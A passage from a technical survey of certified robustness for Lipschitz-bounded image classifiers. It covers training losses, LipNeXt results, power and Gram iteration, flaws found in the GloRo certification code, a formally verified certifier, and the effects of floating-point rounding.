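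In the first pair, the effective constant fell from 15.8 to 11.6 and the bound became tighter, although Losch and colleagues write that their loss raised the effective constant over the baselines. In the SOC network, the effective constant rose from 5.6 to 14.7 and the tightness did not change. VRA rose in both cases, so neither a larger constant nor a tighter bound explains all the gains.

The best amount of slack differed between datasets. On the CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional layers, raising p from 0.01 to 0.8 lowered clean accuracy from 80% to 68%, while VRA peaked at 61.9% at an intermediate value, p = 0.4. Little slack worked best on an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents with a known gap between them. With p = 10⁻¹², the calibrated loss certified every training point at the largest radius that the gap allows, while GloRo left some uncertified.

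In the same experiments, the calibrated loss with a global bound achieved a nine-run average that beat the local bound of Huang and colleagues on the same architectures by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 on Tiny-ImageNet. Improving the loss therefore helped at least as much as using a local bound. The experiments did not combine the two, so a local bound might still improve a network trained with the calibrated loss.

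### Choosing the constant

When the loss has a fixed scale, the choice of Lipschitz constant strongly affects training. Chiron and colleagues trained an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with global bounds fixed at values from 1 to 128. They tested it at radius 0.5 with AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks, and computed VRA at radius 36/255.

An attack within a smaller ball cannot do better than the best attack within a larger one, so accuracy under attack at 36/255 should be at least as high as at 0.5. It also cannot exceed clean accuracy. Subtracting VRA from accuracy under attack at 0.5 and from clean accuracy gives a range for the most that a better bound could add at runtime. The last column shows this range in whole points.

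| Global bound | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy, 0.5 | VRA, 36/255 | Room for a better bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 47.5% | 55.9% | 0 to 7 |
| 4 | 78.2% | 51.8% | 62.1% | 0 to 16 |
| 16 | 85.5% | 46.1% | 47.2% | 0 to 38 |
| 32 | 86.7% | 41.9% | 30.8% | 11 to 56 |
| 128 | 88.6% | 32.8% | 0.8% | 32 to 88 |

The network cannot fit the data well with a bound of 1. Raising the bound to 128 lets it classify well, but its leads are then far too small for the certificate. It still classifies nearly a third of all test images correctly under AutoAttack at 3.5 times the certification radius, yet the global bound certifies almost none. Local bounds could in principle help such a network a great deal, though part of the gap between its certified accuracy and its accuracy under attack may come from the certificate's use of the coarse √2 formula instead of margin Lipschitz constants.

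LiST, the training method that Chiron and colleagues propose, chooses the constant automatically. After each pass through the data, it finds the factor to divide the scores by so that the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions are correct on held-out images. It then divides the allowed constant by that factor. On CIFAR-10, the constant settled at about 35 and varied by less than 3% across starting values from 0.01 to 10.

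That constant gives reliable probabilities but is poor for certification. It gave a VRA of 34.5%, compared with 62.1% for a fixed constant of 4. AutoAttack accuracy was 43.3%, leaving room for VRA to rise by at least 9 points. Subtracting 3 from the correct class's score during training forces the network to give that class a larger lead. This raised VRA to 63.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.6% to 76.9%, so a better bound could add at most 14 points to VRA.

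### LipNeXt

LipNeXt is much larger than its predecessors, and nearly all of its operations preserve distances. Each block multiplies the features at every image position by an orthogonal matrix, shifts some features to neighbouring positions, multiplies by a second orthogonal matrix, and takes the absolute value of three quarters of the features. A final pooling step computes each feature's Euclidean norm over all positions.

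LipNeXt replaces convolution with a shift. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution on one channel, with the image's edges wrapped around, preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a convolution shifts the channel and may reverse its sign. LipNeXt shifts a sixteenth of the features in each of four directions and leaves the rest in place. VRA on CIFAR-10 was 73.2% with this design, 67.4% with every feature shifted, and 53.6% with no shifts.

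The optimiser keeps the matrices orthogonal by multiplying each one by exp(A), where A is a small matrix with Aᵀ = −A. The exponential of such a matrix is orthogonal, so the product is too. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but the steps in large networks are small, so Hu and colleagues use only the first few terms of its series. For the smallest steps, these are I + A + A²/2. In exact arithmetic, such a step can stretch a vector by at most about two parts in ten million. The errors accumulate, so Hu and colleagues replace every matrix with the nearest orthogonal one at the end of each epoch. The training also uses 16-bit numbers, so the exact value of the Lipschitz constant depends on rounding.

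| Dataset | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy | VRA, 36/255 | VRA, 72/255 | VRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64 million | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 256 million | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 256 million | No | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | Yes | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
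| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | No | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

CIFAR-100 has the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10 but in 100 classes. At about the same size and without generated images, LipNeXt beats BRONet by 0.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 36/255, 1.1 on CIFAR-100 and 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size adds another 2.0 to 3.0 points. It does not lead at 108/255 on CIFAR-10, where two older designs, AOL (2022) and SLL (2023), reached 49.0% and 47.1% without generated images, though with clean accuracy below 74%.

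Hu and colleagues trained separate ImageNet networks for radius 36/255 and radius 1. Training separately for each radius is common in work on randomized smoothing, a method that certifies predictions with high probability by averaging over many noisy copies of an input.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy and VRA, 36/255 | Clean accuracy and VRA, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | No | 45.6%, 35.0% | 18.8%, 14.2% |
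| BRONet | 86 million | No | 49.3%, 37.6% | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | Yes | 52.3%, 40.7% | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | No | 55.9%, 40.3% | 40.2%, 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | No | 57.0%, 41.2% | 41.0%, 22.4% |

Hu and colleagues summarise the gains as 8% at radius 1 and 3% at 36/255. The 8% figure is an 8.2-point lead over LiResNet, a network about 40 times smaller. The 3% figure is a 3.6-point lead over BRONet trained without generated images. BRONet trained with generated images is only 0.5 points behind, with less than a twentieth of the parameters.

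Size seems to help at the larger radius. On 400 of the ImageNet classes, making a 32-layer LipNeXt four times as wide raised VRA at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra depth helped less, and going from 64 to 128 layers did not help.

Hu and colleagues do not report accuracy under attack, but a better bound could not raise certified accuracy above clean accuracy. At a radius of 36/255, it could therefore add at most 11.0 points for the largest CIFAR-10 network and 15.8 for the largest ImageNet network. For the 2021 GloRo Net on CIFAR-10, this limit was 18.6 points, and using accuracy under PGD attack instead of clean accuracy reduced it to 10.8. Attacks would probably reduce LipNeXt's limits too. A better bound may add more at larger radii, since the CIFAR-10 limit is 36.9 points at 108/255.

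### Data, losses and scale

Much of the recent progress comes from training on generated images. Adding four million of them raised LiResNet's VRA on CIFAR-10 from 69.8% to 78.1%, according to Lai and colleagues. Brau and colleagues cite an estimate that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to VRA.

The type of layer mattered less. When Lai and colleagues tested seven types in the same overall design, with the same loss and the generated images, VRA on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. The lowest figure came from LOT, which memory limits restricted to two of the usual twelve main layers. BRONet's reflections reached 78.3%, and LiResNet's penalised layers, which do not have to be orthogonal, reached 78.1%.

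On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added BRONet's changes to LiResNet one at a time. A loss that puts less weight on images classified by a large margin added 1.3 points of certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255. A new pooling step and the orthogonal layers added 0.5 points each.

None of these experiments replaces the global bound with a local one while keeping everything else the same. They show that these gains did not require local bounds, but a local bound might have raised the same networks' VRA further. The lack of large networks trained with local bounds may only reflect the memory and time that such training needs. The method of Huang and colleagues also relies on neurons whose output stays constant throughout the ball, and the absolute values in LipNeXt do not stay constant when their inputs vary.

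Training for a global bound may also lower a network's accuracy under attack, which VRA does not measure. In the tests by Chiron and colleagues, an adversarially trained network without a Lipschitz limit kept 61.9% accuracy under AutoAttack at radius 0.5, compared with 53.0% for the more robust LiST network. A certifier that worked well on such a network could reach a higher VRA, but the local bound of Huang and colleagues certified none of the predictions of their own adversarially trained network.

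## Audits of the code that computes the bounds

Every VRA figure depends on a program never returning an upper bound below the true Lipschitz constant. A bound that is too small makes a network look better by raising the tightness ratio and lowering the lead that a prediction needs to be certified. If a bug halved the bound of the CIFAR-10 GloRo Net from 15.8 to 7.9, the tightness ratio would rise from 23% to 47% and the required lead would fall from 2.23 to 1.12, but the network would be no more robust.

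In this example, the search for steep slopes found a slope of 11.0, which would expose the bug. The published GloRo bounds all pass this check, but it could miss a smaller error.

### Power iteration and Gram iteration

The GloRo code uses power iteration, which estimates a layer's spectral norm as ‖Wv‖/‖v‖, the factor by which W stretches the current vector v. W stretches no vector by more than the spectral norm, so the estimate can never be too high. It is too low until v points in the direction that W stretches most.

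A matrix W that multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 9 has spectral norm 10. If power iteration starts from v = (1, 1), each round multiplies the two coordinates of v by 100 and 81, so v turns only slowly towards the first axis.

*Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) introduced Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, which is never below the spectral norm. For W, the Frobenius norm is √(100 + 81), or 13.45. Replacing W with WᵀW squares both stretching factors, to 100 and 81. The Frobenius norm of the new matrix is 128.7, and its square root, 11.34, is a better upper bound on the spectral norm of W. Repeating the step gives factors of 10,000 and 6,561. The larger factor dominates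 more each time, so the bound moves closer to the spectral norm.

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.51 | 13.45 |
| 1 | 9.62 | 11.34 |
| 2 | 9.71 | 10.46 |
| 3 | 9.79 | 10.11 |
| 4 | 9.85 | 10.01 |
| 5 | 9.90 | 10.0002 |

Power iteration can produce false certificates if it is stopped early, whereas Gram iteration only misses some valid ones. Each round of Gram iteration takes more computation because it multiplies two matrices instead of a matrix and a vector, but the method needs far fewer rounds. In one test by Delattre and colleagues, it converged in fewer than 12 rounds, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. The matrix entries grow so quickly in Gram iteration that programs must rescale the matrix in each round. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that the program must undo this rescaling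 at the end, or the result may no longer be an upper bound.

Power iteration slows down as the second-largest stretching factor gets closer to the largest. Prach (2025), in *How Many Power Iteration Steps do 1-Lipschitz Networks Need?*, calculated how bad this can get in a network with 27 layers and about 65,000 values entering each layer. For some weight matrices, getting the product bound to within 10% takes at least 1,000 rounds per layer, and getting it to within 1% takes at least 10,000. (These counts are for the largest eigenvalue of the matrix being iterated. If that matrix is WᵀW, the norm is the square root of the eigenvalue, and about half as many rounds are enough.)

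Prach chose these matrices to be difficult, but suspects that trained networks may resemble them. Training lowers the estimated norm, so it can favour weights for which power iteration underestimates the norm. Prach warns that some published robustness figures may therefore be too high. At the rough rate seen on CIFAR-10, each percent by which a bound is too low would inflate VRA by about 0.2 points, so a bound that is 10% too low would inflate it by about 2 points.

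### Flaws in the GloRo code

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined the code that Leino and colleagues released. They found three flaws, each of which could make the code certify a prediction that is not robust. One routine could return too small a value for a layer's norm. The routine that compares the top score with its rivals contained a faulty comparison. Because floating-point numbers keep only a fixed number of digits, rounding could also shrink a Lipschitz constant, in some cases to zero. Tobler and colleagues reported the first two flaws to the developers as bugs.

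To demonstrate the first flaw, they prepared an MNIST network with no robustness training. At ε = 1.58, the code reported a VRA of 98.42%, compared with 62.8% for the published GloRo Net. They then found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images that the code had certified. The network's true robust accuracy was therefore at most 13.2% (1,318 of the 10,000 test images). Anyone who downloaded such a network and checked it with the GloRo code would have greatly overestimated its robustness.

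Other Lipschitz code has had similar problems. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2025) collects many of the published layers with Lipschitz constants of at most 1 into one library, with tests for them. The tests showed that the original code for the Householder activation lacked a factor of 1/√2, so its Lipschitz constant was √2 instead of 1. Over ten layers, such an error could compound to a factor of 32. Boissin and colleagues also point out that the proofs for SOC layers assume that the image wraps around at its edges, while the code pads the edges with zeros, and they say the effect on the constant is hard to determine.

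Such tests catch large mistakes but do not prove a bound. The library's tests check singular values to within a tolerance of 0.0001 to 0.005, depending on the layer. If each of 27 layers exceeded its nominal Lipschitz constant by 0.005, the network's constant could be 14% above its nominal value.

### A certifier with a proof

Tobler and colleagues wrote a replacement in Dafny, a programming language whose built-in verifier checks programs against mathematical specifications. They proved that if the certifier accepts a vector of scores at radius ε, then every input that produces those scores is locally robust at ε. The proof assumes a few standard facts of linear algebra, such as that the Frobenius norm is at least the spectral norm.

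The program first computes the norms by Gram iteration and multiplies them to get a bound for every pair of classes. It works with exact fractions, which would become unmanageably long, so in each iteration it cuts every entry to 16 decimal places, computes a limit on the resulting error and adds that limit to the norm. Most square roots are not fractions, so the program approximates them with Heron's method, which repeatedly averages a guess r with x/r and approaches √x from above. For √2, starting from 2, it gives 3/2, 17/12 and 577/408, all slightly too large.

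The second stage uses the stored bounds to apply the margin certificate. This takes about 8 milliseconds per prediction, regardless of network size.

| Dataset and radius | Hidden layers | Clean accuracy | VRA, proven code | VRA, GloRo code | Time to compute the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 8 (1,024 neurons) | 98.4% | 95.40% | 95.41% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST, 0.25 | 12 (1,664 neurons) | 89.1% | 79.54% | 79.57% | 20 minutes |
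| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 8 (1,536 neurons) | 57.7% | 35.95% | 36.17% | 19 hours |

Fashion MNIST is a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. The CIFAR-10 bounds take so long to compute because the first layer has 3,072 inputs, which makes WᵀW a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix of exact fractions. The program has to compute the bounds only once per network.

It handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases. This explains why the CIFAR-10 figure is so far below the 58.4% of the published GloRo Net, which uses convolutions and MinMax. The proof itself lowered the figure by only 0.22 points.

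The same comparison is the best evidence about the published GloRo accuracies. On networks trained in the usual way, the flawed code and the proven code disagree on about 22 correctly classified images out of 10,000 at most. Some of those 22 may be robust images that the slightly larger Gram bound fails to certify. Leino and colleagues also state that power iteration must run to convergence before testing, and their PGD accuracies are all above their VRAs, as they should be if the bounds are valid.

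None of this verifies the published figures, because Tobler and colleagues trained their own networks and their certifier cannot handle the original ones. But it gives no reason to think the figures are far off. The study mainly undermines the code's guarantee, especially for networks from untrusted sources. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the GloRo code is good enough for training, but that safety-critical uses need a verified certifier for the final check.

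### Rounding inside the network

The Dafny proof assumes that the network computes its scores exactly. Real networks round after nearly every operation, usually to 32-bit numbers with about seven significant digits. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether this rounding could make the proven certifier wrong.

On all three networks from the earlier study, Murray found certified inputs whose predictions changed within the certified radius, but the radii were only between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the usual radii, a PGD search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixel values found no false certificates. Murray then altered the networks to make their rounding errors about a million times larger without changing their Lipschitz constants, which lowered accuracy by less than two points. The search now found false certificates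 at the usual radii for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images, or 0.25%, 2.5% and 7.9% of those certified.

A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve this, because rounding can make the scores jump between two inputs however close they are. Murray instead adds a separate allowance for rounding. Let m̂(x) be the lead that the computer calculates, and let K bound the steepness of the exact network. Let E₀ limit the rounding error in the lead at x, and let E₁ limit it everywhere in the ε-ball. The prediction is robust if, for every rival class,

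m̂(x) > εK + E₀ + E₁.

The exact lead at x may be smaller than the computed lead by up to E₀. Moving to another point in the ball can reduce the exact lead by up to εK, and rounding at that point can take away up to another E₁. The method calculates E₀ and E₁ layer by layer. Each layer multiplies the incoming error by roughly the layer's spectral norm and adds an error proportional to the size of the values it handles.

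| VRA | Exact arithmetic assumed | Worst-case rounding allowed for | Allowance reduced by measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

For the last column, Murray also ran each network with 64-bit numbers and used the results to tighten the worst-case estimates. CIFAR-10 loses the most because the rounding allowance grows with the length of the input vector, which is about 207 times ε for CIFAR-10. A network with the same hidden layers, trained on handwritten characters whose input vectors are 35 times ε in length, lost only 0.8 points.

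Numerical precision matters more than any of these refinements. Allowing for rounding removed no certificates on any network with 64-bit numbers, but the method certified nothing with 16-bit numbers. Brau and colleagues note that the validity of LipNeXt's certificates, which rely on reduced precision, depends on the arithmetic used throughout the pipeline.

Murray also cut the time needed to compute the CIFAR-10 norms from tens of hours to 19.5 seconds. The new program does the matrix multiplications in 64-bit floating point and adds a proven limit on their rounding error. It also uses WWᵀ when that is smaller than WᵀW, so the matrix for the first CIFAR-10 layer has 512 rows instead of 3,072. The norms agree with the exact-fraction results to within 4 parts in 10¹¹. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a program for verifying mathematical proofs, but the certifier itself is about 2,000 lines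 of unverified Python. It allows for the network's rounding, which the existing proven code ignores.

### Why a local bound is harder to trust

A certifier that uses a global bound does its difficult calculation beforehand, when there is time for exact arithmetic, while one that uses local bounds must repeat the calculation for every input at runtime. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, repeating the 19-hour calculation would take almost 22 years and repeating Murray's version would take 54 hours, although removing inactive neurons would shrink the matrices.

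Auditing a local certifier also means checking more code, because the certifier needs neuron ranges and slope limits before it can compute a bound. An error in any of these steps can make the bound too small. For example, if rounding makes a neuron that can barely switch on look permanently off, the method of Huang and colleagues will delete it and ignore its slope. The published mathematics can also be wrong, as with the invalid constraints in LipSDP-Network.

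Huang and colleagues also use power iteration, so it has to converge for every image and every layer. On the BCP network, their local bound was 2.4% below the global one. Stopping power iteration when the product of the layer norms was 2.4% too low would have produced the same apparent improvement. There is no sign that this happened, but gains this small are convincing only if the errors in the norms are much smaller.

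Murray's certificate also works with a local constant, provided it is sound throughout the ball. Murray kept the global constant because it only has to be computed once, even though there seems to be room for improvement on the CIFAR-10 network. On that network, attacks changed the prediction for at least 33.4% of test images and the global bound certified 46.1% in exact arithmetic, leaving 20.5% undecided.

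Murray compared the global method with DeepPoly, a form of bound propagation that analyses every neuron afresh for each input. DeepPoly had the easier task, because it only had to handle perturbations from a box inside the Euclidean ball. On the CIFAR-10 network, it reached a VRA of 41.3% in exact arithmetic, compared with 36.0% for the global method. Once Murray allowed for 32-bit rounding, DeepPoly fell to 3.0% and the global method to 27.5%, even though the comparison undercounted DeepPoly's rounding errors. DeepPoly adds an allowance for rounding at each product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network. With 64-bit numbers, neither method's VRA fell, so DeepPoly kept its lead. However, it took 195 milliseconds per image on a graphics processor, while the global method took at most about 14 on a laptop.
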